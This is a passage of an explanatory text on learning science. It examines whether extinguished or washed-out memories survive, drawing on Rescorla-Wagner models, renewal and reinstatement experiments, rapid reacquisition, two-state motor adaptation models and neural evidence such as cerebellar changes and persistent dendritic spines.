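### A learning rule that treats extinction as erasure

In 1972, the American psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how conditioning proceeds from trial to trial. For a single signal, it is

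ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

V is the strength of the association between the signal and the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, which is zero if the outcome does not occur. α depends on how noticeable the signal is, and β on the outcome. The animal therefore learns in proportion to its surprise, the difference between what happens (λ) and what it expected from the signal (V).

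Suppose λ is 100 on trials with food and αβ is 0.5, so each trial closes half of the remaining gap. The table shows five training trials, the first five of ten extinction trials, and five retraining trials for one animal.

| Trial | V in first training | V in extinction | V in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 96.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 48.4 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 24.2 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 12.1 | 87.5 |
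| 4 | 93.8 | 6.1 | 93.8 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 3.0 | 96.9 |

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, retraining after extinction should repeat the first training almost exactly. The rule's only record of the past is the associative strength, V, so once V has returned to zero, a trained animal is in the same state as one that has never heard the signal. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes this prediction as the main weakness of the rule and of many similar models, and reports wide agreement that it is wrong.

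A defender of the rule could explain some savings with a subthreshold trace. Suppose the animal responds only when V is above 20. It would stop responding after three extinction trials, when V is 12.1, and one new pairing would then raise V to 56 instead of 50. But V keeps falling if extinction continues after the response has gone, so this head start would shrink. An animal given many more extinction trials after it stops responding should therefore show little or no savings.

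### Responses that return without retraining

Pavlov found that an extinguished response comes back after a rest, even though the signal has not been paired with food again. This spontaneous recovery tends to grow with the length of the wait. According to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, rats tested up to 14 days after the extinction of a fear were more afraid the longer they had waited. The simple Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce this result, because V, the strength of the association, changes only on trials.

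Many later experiments measured fear by conditioned suppression. A rat presses a lever for food, and the experimenter measures how much it slows down when a tone that used to precede a shock comes on. The usual score is the number of presses during the tone divided by the total presses during the tone and an equal period just before it. A rat that presses 20 times in the minute before the tone and 5 times during a one-minute tone scores 5 / 25, or 0.2. A score of 0.5 means the tone has no effect, and a score of 0 means the rat stops pressing.

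Fear can also return when the animal's surroundings change, an effect called renewal. Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles reported it in 1979, and *Appetitive conditioning is not context specific when learned during extinction* describes a classic example by Bouton and King from 1983. Rats heard a tone paired with shocks in one Skinner box, a chamber with a lever and a food dispenser. Some then heard the tone without shocks in the same box, and others heard it without shocks in a different one. When both groups heard the tone in the original box, the rats that had undergone extinction in the other box were afraid again.

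Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, tested whether the original box had simply reminded these rats of the shocks. They trained and extinguished the response in one box, then presented the signal in another. The response returned in experiments with shock and with food, even when the two boxes were equally familiar and equally linked with the outcome. Leaving the place of extinction is therefore enough to bring the response back, even without returning to the place of training. What the rats learned in extinction seemed to depend more on their surroundings than what they learned in training did.

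More extinction does not necessarily prevent renewal. In 2001, Rauhut and colleagues gave rats 12 conditioning trials in one context, then either 20 or 100 extinction trials in another. Both groups were equally afraid when they returned to the first context. If the returning fear had depended on a small remnant of V, the extra 80 trials should have reduced it.

In reinstatement, the outcome alone brings the response back. Rescorla and Heth demonstrated this in 1975 by extinguishing rats' fear of a signal and then giving them shocks without the signal. The rats were afraid the next time the signal came on, even though they had received no new pairings from which to relearn the connection.

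Shocks are more effective at reinstating fear of the signal when they are given in the box where the test takes place than when they are given somewhere else, and the more the rat has come to fear that box, the stronger the reinstatement. The rat seems to combine an expectation of shock in that box with what it still knows about the signal, rather than just becoming more fearful of everything.

In *The erasure of reinstated fear*, Rescorla and Cunningham (1977) extinguished rats' fear of a signal, then reinstated it by giving shocks alone. Before testing the original signal, they presented a second frightening signal without a shock. This sharply reduced the reinstated fear, in some circumstances almost to nothing, and the reduction was greater when the second signal was more frightening. If the shocks had strengthened the original signal's own association, presenting a different signal should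 not have undone the effect.

The three kinds of return probably don't share one mechanism. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf in aging mice* cites evidence that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, can abolish renewal but not reinstatement. Damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, can abolish reinstatement but not the other two. Each return is evidence against complete erasure, since the animals responded to the signal without new pairings. If a response returns only partly, though, extinction could still have weakened the association.

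### Extinction and forgetting by disuse

Ebbinghaus forgot his lists during intervals when he did not study them. In extinction, an animal repeatedly meets the signal without the outcome that used to follow it, and its response disappears because of those trials, not because time has passed. Extinction trials and the passage of time can have very different effects on the same response.

In *Optogenetic conditioning of paradigm and pattern discrimination in the rat somatosensory system*, rats learned to lick for a reward when they received a blue-light stimulus. After 14 to 40 days without training, they responded about as quickly and successfully as they had at the end of their first training day. But when the light no longer led to a reward, their success rate fell below 50 per cent in the first session, so extinction weakened the response more than weeks without training did.

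*Cotesia glomerata*, a wasp that lays its eggs in caterpillars, shows the same difference over hours. *Memory extinction and spontaneous recovery shaping parasitoid foraging behavior* reports that wasps trained on black mustard plants still preferred them four hours later. Wasps that had an extinction experience ten minutes after training, on a plant with traces of caterpillars, then showed no preference for black mustard.

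Animals can forget more of what they learned as time passes, but a longer wait after extinction can make the extinguished response more likely to recover.

Responses lost through disuse can also return without retraining. In *Reactivation of infant memory*, Carolyn Rovee-Collier and colleagues taught three-month-old babies to kick to move a mobile above the crib. Without a reminder, the babies had typically forgotten this completely after eight days. Babies who briefly saw the mobile move 24 hours before the test showed no forgetting after two weeks, or even after four.

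The mobile did not move during the test, so the babies could not relearn then that kicking moved it. Temporary excitement is also an unlikely explanation, because the test came a day after the reminder. The babies then forgot again along the same curve as after their first learning, as if the reminder had restored the memory to roughly its original state.

Rovee-Collier and colleagues concluded that memory failures in young babies are best viewed as failures of retrieval. The babies showed no sign of remembering at eight days, but they clearly still retained something that a cue could bring back. But the conclusion is broader than the evidence, since the longest interval was four weeks and a memory that a reminder can restore after a month may still disappear later.

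A reminder supplies part of the original experience, as the shock does in reinstatement, but not the association being tested, so it differs from both an ordinary retrieval cue and retraining.

### Rapid reacquisition

Reacquisition is renewed training after extinction. When it takes fewer trials than the first training, it is the animal counterpart of savings. In a standard demonstration, Napier, Macrae and Kehoe (1992) reported rapid reacquisition in rabbits. They measured closure of the nictitating membrane, a third eyelid that a rabbit learns to close in response to a signal that comes shortly before an irritation near the eye.

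*Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice Is Dependent upon the Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex, Cerebellum, and Amygdala* reports a similar experiment with nine mice that had learned to blink at a signal. Within three extinction sessions, they were responding on fewer than 5 per cent of trials. When they were retrained, every mouse responded again on more than half of the trials within one to three sessions, and they relearned the response faster than they had first learned it.

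The blinks became smaller during extinction but still peaked at the same moment after the signal. Kehoe, Ludvig and Sutton found something similar in rabbits in *Time course of the rabbit's conditioned nictitating membrane movements during acquisition, extinction, and reacquisition*. The size of the response changed greatly through training, extinction and retraining, while its duration stayed largely constant. Extinction therefore seems to reduce how much an animal responds without destroying the form of the response. That form can only be observed on trials when the animal still responds, so these results do not show that knowledge of the timing survives once responding has stopped.

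In *Repeated acquisitions and extinctions in classical conditioning of the rabbit nictitating membrane response*, Kehoe put rabbits through successive rounds of training and extinction. The rabbits learned faster in each round than in the one before, with the largest and most reliable gain between the first and second. Ebbinghaus had similarly sped up when he relearned the same rows each day.

Some of this speed could come from learning to learn, which Macrae and Kehoe (1999) treated as a second form of savings in *Savings after extinction in conditioning of the rabbit's nictitating membrane response*. After extinction, they retrained some rabbits with the original signal and trained others with a signal for a different sense, a cross-modal comparison. The new signal involves the same task and outcome as the original but not the learned connection, so it serves the same purpose as a new list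 in a human experiment.

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, incomplete extinction leaves some associative strength, V, which gives relearning a head start. Extending extinction tests this explanation because it should shrink the head start. In *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear*, rats learned to fear a chamber in which they received a single shock per training session, then spent either 2 or 12 sessions there without shocks. Both groups relearned the fear rapidly. If each session without shocks halved V, two sessions would leave a quarter of it and twelve only 0.02 per cent, too little to make retraining noticeably faster.

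The same paper points out that rapid reacquisition has an advantage over the other ways to reveal an extinguished memory, because the experimenter can compare the effect of the same conditioning trial before and after extinction. Renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery show that the animal still tends to respond, but not how extinction has changed what it learns from the next pairing.

### When reacquisition is slow

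Reacquisition after extinction can be slow, so *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing* is too general in describing faster reacquisition as a consistent finding. In 1986, Bouton found that after extensive extinction, rats relearned a fear more slowly than other rats learned about a new signal. Danguir and Nicolaïdis had reported slow relearning in 1977, in rats that learned to avoid a taste paired with illness.

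One explanation is that the animal has stopped paying attention to the signal. After hearing a tone many times with no consequence, a rat may notice it less and so learn more slowly when the tone has a consequence again. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this would mean a lower α.

Lower attention could hide a surviving association. If V has fallen only to 20, but αβ is now 0.25 instead of 0.5, the rat's V would rise to 40, 55 and 66 over three pairings. In a rat that had never heard the tone, it would reach 50, 75 and 88. The experienced rat would learn more slowly even though it still had some of the old association. A zero or negative saving therefore does not prove that the association was erased.

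As with human savings, whether relearning looks fast depends on the baseline. A rat can relearn an extinguished fear faster than it first learned it, but more slowly than an equally experienced rat learns to fear a new signal.

### Explanations that depend on context

In its full form, the Rescorla-Wagner rule adds up the strengths of everything present on a trial, including the surroundings:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

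This allows the rule to explain more than its simple form does. Suppose a tone has a strength of 100 when extinction begins in a new box, and the tone and the box are equally noticeable. Both lose the same amount on every trial without a shock, until the tone is at 50 and the box is at −50, which add up to zero. The box now inhibits fear. The rat is no longer surprised when no shock comes, so further extinction teaches it nothing, which fits the equal renewal after 20 and 100 trials. In another box without this inhibition, the tone still has a strength of 50, so the rat is afraid again.

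*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* adds the assumption that inhibition decays with time. If the box's inhibition fades from −50 to −25, the total for the tone in that box rises from 0 to 25, which is spontaneous recovery. In a different box, the total stays at 50. The model therefore predicts smaller spontaneous recovery outside the place of extinction. According to the paper, no known experiment had tested this.

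However, adding up strengths does not explain rapid reacquisition in the box where extinction took place. The total there starts at zero, as it did in first training, and each pairing raises it by the same steps as before. The tone has kept half of its strength, but inhibition from the box cancels that half until the inhibition decays or the rat leaves the box.

Bouton proposes that extinction adds a second memory and leaves the first in place. The tone now means both "shock" and "no shock", and the context determines which meaning the animal retrieves. Moving the animal to a different box weakens retrieval of the extinction memory, so fear returns. If the passage of time also counts as a change of context, this explains spontaneous recovery too.

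On this account, the speed of retraining depends on which memory the situation brings back. In the box where extinction took place, the rat should tend to remember that the tone is harmless, which could make retraining slow. Bouton and his colleagues proposed, to explain rapid reacquisition, that recent trials are also part of the context. During first training, one pairing usually followed another, while in extinction no pairings occurred. The first pairings of retraining therefore remind the animal of training, and the old response returns quickly.

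This trial-signalling account predicts rapid reacquisition mainly when an animal's first training included many pairings, because these give it more opportunity to learn that one pairing follows another. It also predicts that retraining will be slower if the experimenter includes a few pairings in extinction, because a pairing then no longer reliably means that more will follow. Any account based only on V predicts the reverse, because the occasional pairings would keep V higher than ordinary extinction does. With the values used earlier, a single pairing would bring V from near zero back to about 50.

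Bouton, Woods and Pineño tested this in 2004 with rats that learned to expect food. Occasional pairings with food during extinction slowed the loss of the response, as both accounts predict. When full training resumed, they also made reacquisition slower than after ordinary extinction, a result that only the trial-signalling account predicts.

The same reasoning suggests that occasional pairings should be less effective against spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, since neither test begins with a pairing. Quintero Felipe, Flores and colleagues report such limits for fear in *Limitations of occasional reinforced extinction to alleviate spontaneous recovery and reinstatement effects* and interpret them as evidence for trial-signalling. A treatment that slows the relearning of a fear may therefore not stop it from returning in other ways.

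Kehoe's results with rabbits are harder to explain in terms of context. Kehoe argued that they challenge the theory that context controls extinction but fit accounts based on attention or on layered networks of associations. If training and extinction each leave a lasting memory, the animals should become faster at both with practice. Successive trainings did become faster, but extinction took about as long each time. Lasting changes in the cerebellum, which the eyelid response depends on, are another possible cause of faster retraining.

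### Can rewards erase the memory of a signal?

In ordinary extinction, the animal gets the signal without the outcome. In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse, giving mice the outcome without the signal. They predicted that this would remove the memory that ordinary extinction leaves in place.

The prediction comes from a model in which an animal stores how often the signal came before the reward, instead of how often the reward followed the signal. The two can differ greatly. If a tone precedes every reward but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the backward association is 100 per cent and the forward one 10 per cent. The animal works out what to expect after the tone with Bayes' rule:

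P(tone → reward) = P(tone ← reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

During ordinary extinction, the mouse receives no rewards, so it stops expecting anything after the tone. But the backward association, from the reward to the tone before it, changes only when a reward arrives. It therefore remains intact, and the response returns quickly once rewards resume. To weaken it, experimenters must give the mouse rewards that the tone did not precede.

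Jeong and colleagues tested this in several stages.

1. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half of the time. The researchers counted licks after the tone and before the reward.
2. One group then heard A without rewards. Another heard A without rewards mixed with trials on which B still led to a reward half of the time. This continued until the mice no longer licked in response to A.
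3. Both groups heard both tones without rewards.
4. Both groups went back to the original training.

Every mouse in the comparison had learned the response in the original training. After ordinary extinction, mice relearned the response to A within a few trials, much faster than they had first learned it. Mice that had received rewards after B relearned A about as slowly as the first time, and 7 of the 19 did not relearn it at all. They relearned B quickly, which shows that the effect was specific to A.

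A rival explanation is that mice infer which situation they are in, such as "training" or "extinction", and keep a separate memory for each. Continued rewards after B might make the mice think they were still in training, so they would revise the original memory of A instead of forming a new one. To test this, Jeong and colleagues gave another group five daily sessions with A alone and no rewards, followed by sessions with B and rewards. By the time the rewards resumed, the mice had not responded to A for more than two days. If they had already come to treat extinction as a new situation, their original memory of A should have remained intact, but they still relearned A slowly and B quickly.

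When the later sessions contained rewards without any tone, the mice relearned both tones slowly. Jeong and colleagues also suppressed dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward that followed B. These mice relearned A rapidly, as if the rewards had not affected their memory of it. They still drank the sugar water normally, but they responded less to both tones during the suppression, so the procedure may have been more like ordinary extinction.

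The results are good evidence that what happens between training and retraining can remove savings, but weaker evidence that the memory was gone. If the mice had simply lost the association, they should have relearned A like new animals, but more than a third never relearned the response, though all of them had learned it before. Jeong and colleagues suggest that a mouse may be more hesitant about a connection it has unlearned before. That hesitation would be retained from the mouse's experience with A, and it could hide savings as reduced attention does.

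A new tone would help to separate these possibilities. At the start of retraining, the experimenter could introduce a tone C, unfamiliar to the mice, with the same chance of a reward as A. Because of their experience with the task, the mice might learn C faster than they first learned A. If they relearned A at the same speed as they learned C, that would be much better evidence of erasure. If they relearned A more slowly than they learned C, some effect of the earlier experience must have survived, and it could be masking savings.

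The model can accommodate both this finding and reinstatement, in which shocks without the signal bring fear back, although the two seem to conflict. A few outcomes after extinction raise P(reward), or its equivalent for shocks, so the animal responds again while the backward association is still strong. Many more outcomes would weaken that association. Jeong and colleagues also found slower relearning after extra outcomes when the outcomes were alcohol or shocks. Rauhut and colleagues had already reported in 2001 that presenting the signal and the shock separately during extinction prevented both renewal and rapid reacquisition. In the new experiments, the effect persisted even when ordinary extinction followed, but earlier experiments with pigeons gave a different result.

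Re-exposing people to drugs or traumatic events to weaken a memory would often be unsafe or unethical, so Jeong and colleagues also looked for a way to slow relearning after ordinary extinction. During retraining, they silenced part of the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, for five seconds after each reward. The mice relearned much more slowly until the silencing stopped. Silencing also slowed first learning in another group, so this region's role is not specific to relearning. Slower relearning here doesn't suggest that the memory had been erased, because the researchers intervened only after retraining had begun.

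## Why relearning is faster: surviving trace or changed learning

Slow relearning can hide a memory, as it may have done in some of these mice. Fast relearning could have two explanations. Part of the old memory may remain and give the learner a head start, or the learner may start at a beginner's level but gain more from each trial.

Suppose a beginner closes 20 per cent of the gap to perfect performance on each trial. One person relearns at the same rate but starts at 36 per cent, the level a beginner reaches after two trials. Another person relearns from zero but closes 36 per cent of the gap on each trial. The table gives their scores in per cent.

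| Trials | Beginner | Head start | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 49 | 36 |
| 2 | 36 | 59 | 59 |
| 3 | 49 | 67 | 74 |
| 4 | 59 | 74 | 83 |
| 6 | 74 | 83 | 93 |
| 8 | 83 | 89 | 97 |

With a criterion of 59 per cent, the beginner needs four trials and both relearners need two, so both save 50 per cent. A savings score at that criterion can't tell them apart. With a criterion of 83 per cent, the beginner needs eight trials, the person with the head start six and the faster learner four. The head start is always worth two trials, so its share of the work shrinks as the criterion rises, while the higher rate halves the work at any criterion. (The formula that equates savings with surviving memory strength assumes a head start and an unchanged rate.)

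A simpler check is to test people before they relearn anything. The person with the head start would already score 36 per cent. But this works only if what remains affects the test score, and in the most interesting cases of savings it doesn't. A person who scores zero may be learning faster than a beginner, or may have a head start that the test can't detect.

### How two memories can cancel out

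Researchers have examined this problem most closely in experiments on reaching. In one version, a person holds the handle of a robotic arm and reaches for a target while the robot pushes their hand sideways. At first the push throws them off course, but over many reaches they learn to press against it. If the robot then pushes the other way for a few reaches, they stop pressing in the direction they had learned. When the original push returns, they adapt to it faster than they did at first.

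Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, explained this with two processes that learn from the same errors. One learns quickly and forgets quickly, and the other learns slowly and forgets slowly. If d(n) is the robot's push on reach n and x(n) is how much of it the person compensates for, the model is

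e(n) = d(n) − x(n)

x_fast(n+1) = A_fast·x_fast(n) + B_fast·e(n)

x_slow(n+1) = A_slow·x_slow(n) + B_slow·e(n)

x(n) = x_fast(n) + x_slow(n)

Here e is the error, A is the share of its current state that a process keeps from one reach to the next, and B is the share of the error that it adds. The best fit to the experiment was A = 0.59 and B = 0.21 for the fast process, and A = 0.992 and B = 0.02 for the slow one. The fast process therefore corrects about ten times as much of each error, but by the next reach it has lost about two fifths of what it had learned.

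The next table applies these values to a push of 100 units. The person makes 100 reaches against it, then three against a push of the same size in the opposite direction, and then meets the original push again. The last two rows show a beginner for comparison.

| Stage | Fast | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 reaches | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| After 3 reversed reaches | −47 | 46 | −1 |
| Relearning, after 1 reach | −6 | 47 | 41 |
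| Relearning, after 3 reaches | 14 | 49 | 63 |
| Beginner, after 1 reach | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Beginner, after 3 reaches | 31 | 5 | 36 |

After the three reversed reaches, the person behaves almost exactly like someone who has never met the robot. But the slow process still has most of what it learned, and the fast process is cancelling it. When the original push returns, the fast process quickly stops opposing the slow one, so the person adapts quickly. On a graph this would look like a higher learning rate, since the relearner starts at about zero and climbs more steeply than the beginner. But A and B never changed, and the relearner is faster because the slow process kept its earlier learning.

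The model can be tested without relearning. If people make no errors after the reversed reaches, neither process has anything to learn from, and both decay. The fast process decays first, so the total then mostly reflects the slow one. In the example, the total would rise from −1 to about 42 within ten reaches, then fall to 20 by the hundredth.

Smith and colleagues tested this with 14 people. Each made about 130 reaches towards the body while the robot pushed their hand one way, with occasional test reaches among them, and then 15 while it pushed the opposite way. The robot then held the hand in a narrow channel, within 0.6 millimetres of a straight path, and measured how hard the person pressed against the sides. At first people pressed very little, or in the direction that countered the second push. Over the next 10 to 20 reaches they began to press in the direction they had learned first,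 although nothing was pushing them. This pressing then slowly faded. The rebound appeared whichever direction people had learned first.

The rebound was small, as the model predicts, because 15 reversed reaches undo far more of the slow process's learning than three do. It is still good evidence that some of the first learning survived, because a model with a single process predicts no rebound. So does the basic form of a rival model that Kojima and colleagues proposed in 2004 for monkeys' eye movements, in which one process learns to increase the size of a movement and the other to decrease it.

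A hidden head start on one push can also make people slower to learn the opposite push. If the person in the example faced the opposite push, they would compensate for only 9 units of it after three more reaches, while a beginner would compensate for 36. Earlier studies had found this kind of interference. It gives experimenters another way to distinguish a surviving memory from a general increase in learning rate, which should help people with either push.

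The equations do not identify where the two processes are or how they are connected. People would behave in exactly the same way whether both processes learned from errors separately or a fast one learned from errors and gradually trained a slow one. Smith and colleagues add that both processes might operate within a single synapse.

### Savings after a long washout

The two-state model explains savings after a few reversed reaches, because reversal leaves the two processes in opposition. It explains savings less well when the experimenter removes the disturbance and lets people reach normally for a long time, because both processes then decay towards zero and the next round of learning should repeat the first.

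Zarahn, Weston and colleagues (2008) compared the two situations in *Explaining Savings for Visuomotor Adaptation*. They used a different disturbance, in which people moved a cursor without seeing their hand and the cursor travelled at an angle to the hand's direction. To hit the target, people had to angle their movement the other way.

Six people made 80 reaches with the cursor rotated by 30 degrees, then 8 with the opposite rotation, then 80 with the original one. Eight others made 80 reaches with a 45-degree rotation, then 40 with a normal cursor, then 80 more with the rotation. Both groups began relearning with errors close to those they had made when they first began learning.

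Zarahn and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 30 reaches of each learning phase. At the average fitted rates, the error shrank by about 15 per cent per reach in the first phase and about 47 per cent in the second. The learning rate increased by almost the same amount in both groups, though the increase varied greatly from person to person.

On average, the two-state model accounted for 65 per cent of the savings after opposite rotation but only 1.5 per cent after normal reaching. With the average values fitted to the normal-reaching group, 40 normal reaches would leave less than 1 per cent of the slow process's learning, far too little to speed relearning. When the researchers let A and B take new values in each phase, the model accounted for 86 per cent of the savings in that group. In a simpler version with one process, the share of each error that people corrected rose from 0.15 during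 first learning to 0.38 during relearning.

These results favour changed learning over a surviving trace, but with three cautions. First, the more flexible model has twice as many free constants, and its advantage on Akaike's criterion was not statistically reliable in either group. Second, the argument against fixed rates applies to any number of processes, but only if the washout outlasts the slowest one, and *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* (2020) provides evidence for processes slower than the two in the original model. Third, normal trials did remove the savings in the monkeys that Kojima and colleagues studied, as expected if savings come from a surviving trace.

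Zarahn and colleagues describe the change as metalearning, or learning to learn. Someone who has generally become better at adapting should also learn a new disturbance faster, but everyone in the experiment relearned a rotation they had already encountered. The experiment can't distinguish a general improvement from one limited to that rotation, which would require the person to have stored something about it.

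*Savings for visuomotor adaptation require prior history of error, not prior repetition* (2016) reports what happened when researchers separately varied whether people had already experienced similar errors and whether they had already repeated the corrective movement. Experiencing the errors was necessary and sufficient for savings, while repeating the movement was neither. So people may keep a heightened response to a familiar kind of error without keeping the movement. But a familiar error could also remind them of how they dealt with it last time.

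### Remembering what to do

Someone who remembers that the cursor veers left and that aiming right fixes it can correct most of the error after a reach or two. A curve fitted to their performance would show a high learning rate, even though they would mainly be remembering a solution. Zarahn and colleagues discounted this explanation because earlier work by two of them had suggested that deliberate strategies play no part in learning rotations. John Krakauer, who worked on both studies, later helped produce some of the best evidence that strategies do play a part.

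Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015), in *The Influence of Movement Preparation Time on the Expression of Visuomotor Learning*, reasoned that people need time to apply a strategy. Fourteen people learned a 30-degree rotation one day and relearned it the next, with some normal reaches in between. They had to start each movement on the last of four tones. The target had usually been in place for 1.5 seconds by then, but on one reach in five it jumped to the other side about 0.3 seconds before they had to move, which left just enough time to react.

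People adapted faster on the second day in the unhurried reaches, by about 10 degrees in the first few, but not in the hurried ones. They did start the second day with a bias of about 3 degrees in the learned direction, so some memory that needed no preparation time had survived, but it was too small to explain the savings. Haith and colleagues suggest that the memory behind savings is more like knowledge that people can consciously recall than like a motor skill.

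The evidence from hurried reaches is weaker than that from unhurried ones. The researchers measured the initial learning rate by comparing the last five reaches to the target before the rotation began with the first five after. Only one reach in each set of five was hurried. Ten people remained after the researchers excluded those who had missed the jump. They calculated that eight would be enough to detect a gain of 6 degrees, but a gain of 2 or 3 degrees could easily have gone undetected. Learning on hurried reaches was also gradual, so there was little early learning to speed up.

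Avraham, Morehead and colleagues (2021), in *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects on explicit and implicit learning processes*, used instructions to separate the two kinds of learning. Twenty-four people learned a 45-degree rotation, reached normally for a long time and then learned the rotation again. On most reaches they tried to get the cursor to the target. On others the cursor disappeared, and the researchers told them to drop any strategy and reach straight for the target. If their hand still went off to one side, they had adapted without intending to, which psychologists call implicit adaptation.

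When people were free to use strategies, they corrected 18.7 degrees more early in the second learning than early in the first. They also started moving sooner, after 695 milliseconds rather than 858, as if they no longer had to work out what to do. Implicit adaptation improved by only 2.8 degrees at that stage, and Avraham and colleagues suspect that some people had not completely dropped their strategy. Implicit adaptation had become weaker by the end of the second learning. When everyone then reached without a cursor and without a strategy, their hands deviated 3.5 degrees less than after the first.

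A second experiment gave people no reason to use a strategy. Sixteen people saw a cursor that always travelled 15 degrees to one side of the target, wherever they moved their hand. The researchers told them to ignore it and reach for the target. Their hands gradually drifted the other way, although nobody reported noticing. The second time they saw this cursor, their hands had drifted 3.3 degrees less by the end of the learning phase and 5.0 degrees less just afterwards. An online replication with 48 people found the same pattern. Another 16 people saw the misleading cursor in one long block, without a break for normal reaching. Their hands did not drift back, so fatigue or boredom with the cursor probably does not explain the smaller drift.

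The reliable finding is that people ended up with less implicit adaptation the second time. This doesn't show that they relearned at a slower rate, because early in the second learning the drift was only 1.8 degrees smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Avraham and colleagues also reviewed 13 earlier experiments and found that implicit adaptation was usually weaker the second time. The experiments that found a noticeable gain all required people to switch between using a strategy and dropping it.

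Weaker relearning is still an effect of earlier experience. After the washout, people reached almost normally, but their response to the misleading cursor differed from a beginner's. They may have become less sensitive to a familiar error, or their memory of normal reaching may have interfered, just as remembering that a tone was harmless may slow a rat's relearning to fear it.

Implicit learning might also look unchanged or weaker because strategies leave it less error to learn from. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* (2022) reanalyses the data on hurried and unhurried reaches and argues that strategies and implicit adaptation compete for the same error. Suppose a strategy removes 20 degrees of a 45-degree error the first time and 35 degrees the second. Implicit adaptation then has 25 degrees to learn from the first time and only 10 the second. Even if its rate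 doubled from 10 to 20 per cent of the error, it would gain 2 degrees on the next reach instead of 2.5. A faster strategy could therefore hide faster implicit learning. This can't account for the second experiment by Avraham and colleagues, in which the error stayed at 15 degrees whatever people did.

More practice doesn't seem to make the strategy automatic either. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (2021), 12 people practised with a 45-degree rotation for an hour a day and reported where they were aiming. Deliberate aiming accounted for 28.1 degrees of their correction on the first day and 30.7 on the fifth. The implicit part fell from 16.7 to 13.9 degrees, though it varied greatly between people by the fifth day.

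All these experiments except the one with the misleading cursor used large disturbances. According to *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, a 2024 review, people adjust their strategies to the size of a rotation, while implicit learning is much the same over a wide range of sizes. Strategies therefore contribute most when the rotation is large. People may never develop a strategy for a disturbance too small to notice, so any savings there would need another explanation.

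Researchers have not settled how much of motor savings comes from strategy. *Savings in visuomotor learning are associated with connectivity changes within a cerebello-thalamo-cortical network encoding movement errors* (2025) links savings in 24 people to changes in how the cerebellum, which is essential for adaptation, works with the cerebral cortex. That seems to fit a change in error-driven learning better than a remembered strategy. But the link is a correlation, the paper describes its sample as slightly too small, and the same network could be responding to the smaller errors that a good strategy leaves. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* (2026) describes the experimental findings as sometimes conflicting and presents a computer model that reproduces four forms of savings, which may well have more than one cause.

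### Looking for the remainder in the nervous system

Behavioural experiments only let researchers infer that a trace of the memory remains. Some physiologists have looked for this trace directly, in animals that no longer behave as if they remember.

The closest match to the two-state model comes from the rabbit's eyelid response. The outer layer of the cerebellum, the cortex, inhibits a deeper group of cells, the nucleus, which drives the blink. Medina, Garcia and Mauk (2001), in *A mechanism for savings in the cerebellum*, proposed that both parts change during training, but that extinction mainly reverses the change in the cortex. Once the cortex inhibits the nucleus strongly again, the rabbit stops blinking. The renewed inhibition also protects the nucleus from further unlearning, so part of its change survives and speeds up retraining.

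They tested the idea with computer simulations and with a drug that temporarily blocked the cortex's inhibition of the nucleus. Under the drug, rabbits whose blink had been extinguished still responded to the signal, though the blink was early and poorly timed. This response had developed gradually over days of training, and according to Smith and colleagues its size correlated with how much faster the rabbits relearned. The correlation links the surviving change in the nucleus to savings, whereas the response alone would show only that some change had survived. It doesn't prove that the change caused the savings. To show that, an experimenter would have to remove only the change in the nucleus and find that the advantage disappeared.

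Other findings fit the same division of labour. In *Savings and extinction of conditioned eyeblink responses in fragile X syndrome* (2008), people with fragile X, a genetic condition that affects the cells of the cerebellar cortex, acquired a conditioned blink poorly but relearned it normally. Herzfeld, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Principles of operation of a cerebellar learning circuit*, studied how monkeys learn to follow moving objects with their eyes. From the monkeys' behaviour and a model of the circuit, they concluded that the cortex learns fast but retains little, and passes what it has learned to the nucleus, which learns more slowly but retains it well.

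Smith and colleagues also point to recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys that had learned to resist a push and then stopped. Activity remained altered in two classes of cells. Each class alone would have predicted a different force, but their contributions summed to zero. This looks much like a slow and a fast process cancelling each other, although the monkeys were highly practised and the recordings came from a different part of the brain.

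#### Spines that outlast an experience

What remains can also be a physical structure. In *Experience leaves a lasting structural trace in cortical circuits* (2009), Hofer, Mrsic-Flogel and colleagues temporarily closed one eye of adult mice, which makes the visual cortex more responsive to the open eye. They repeatedly imaged dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths on which a nerve cell receives many of its connections.

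During the first closure, new spines formed at twice the usual rate on one type of cell. After the eye reopened, the cortex's responses returned to normal, but many of the new spines stayed. When the researchers closed the same eye again, the responses shifted faster than before, but spine formation did not increase. The connections the cortex had needed to build the first time may already have been there.

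The extra spines look like a physical head start, and they explain how the cortex could change faster the second time without growing spines faster. But nobody removed them to test whether the advantage would disappear. The mice also had not learned an item they could recall. Their visual system had adjusted to the loss of input from one eye, and the same adjustment was useful when the loss recurred.

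#### A memory restored in a sea slug

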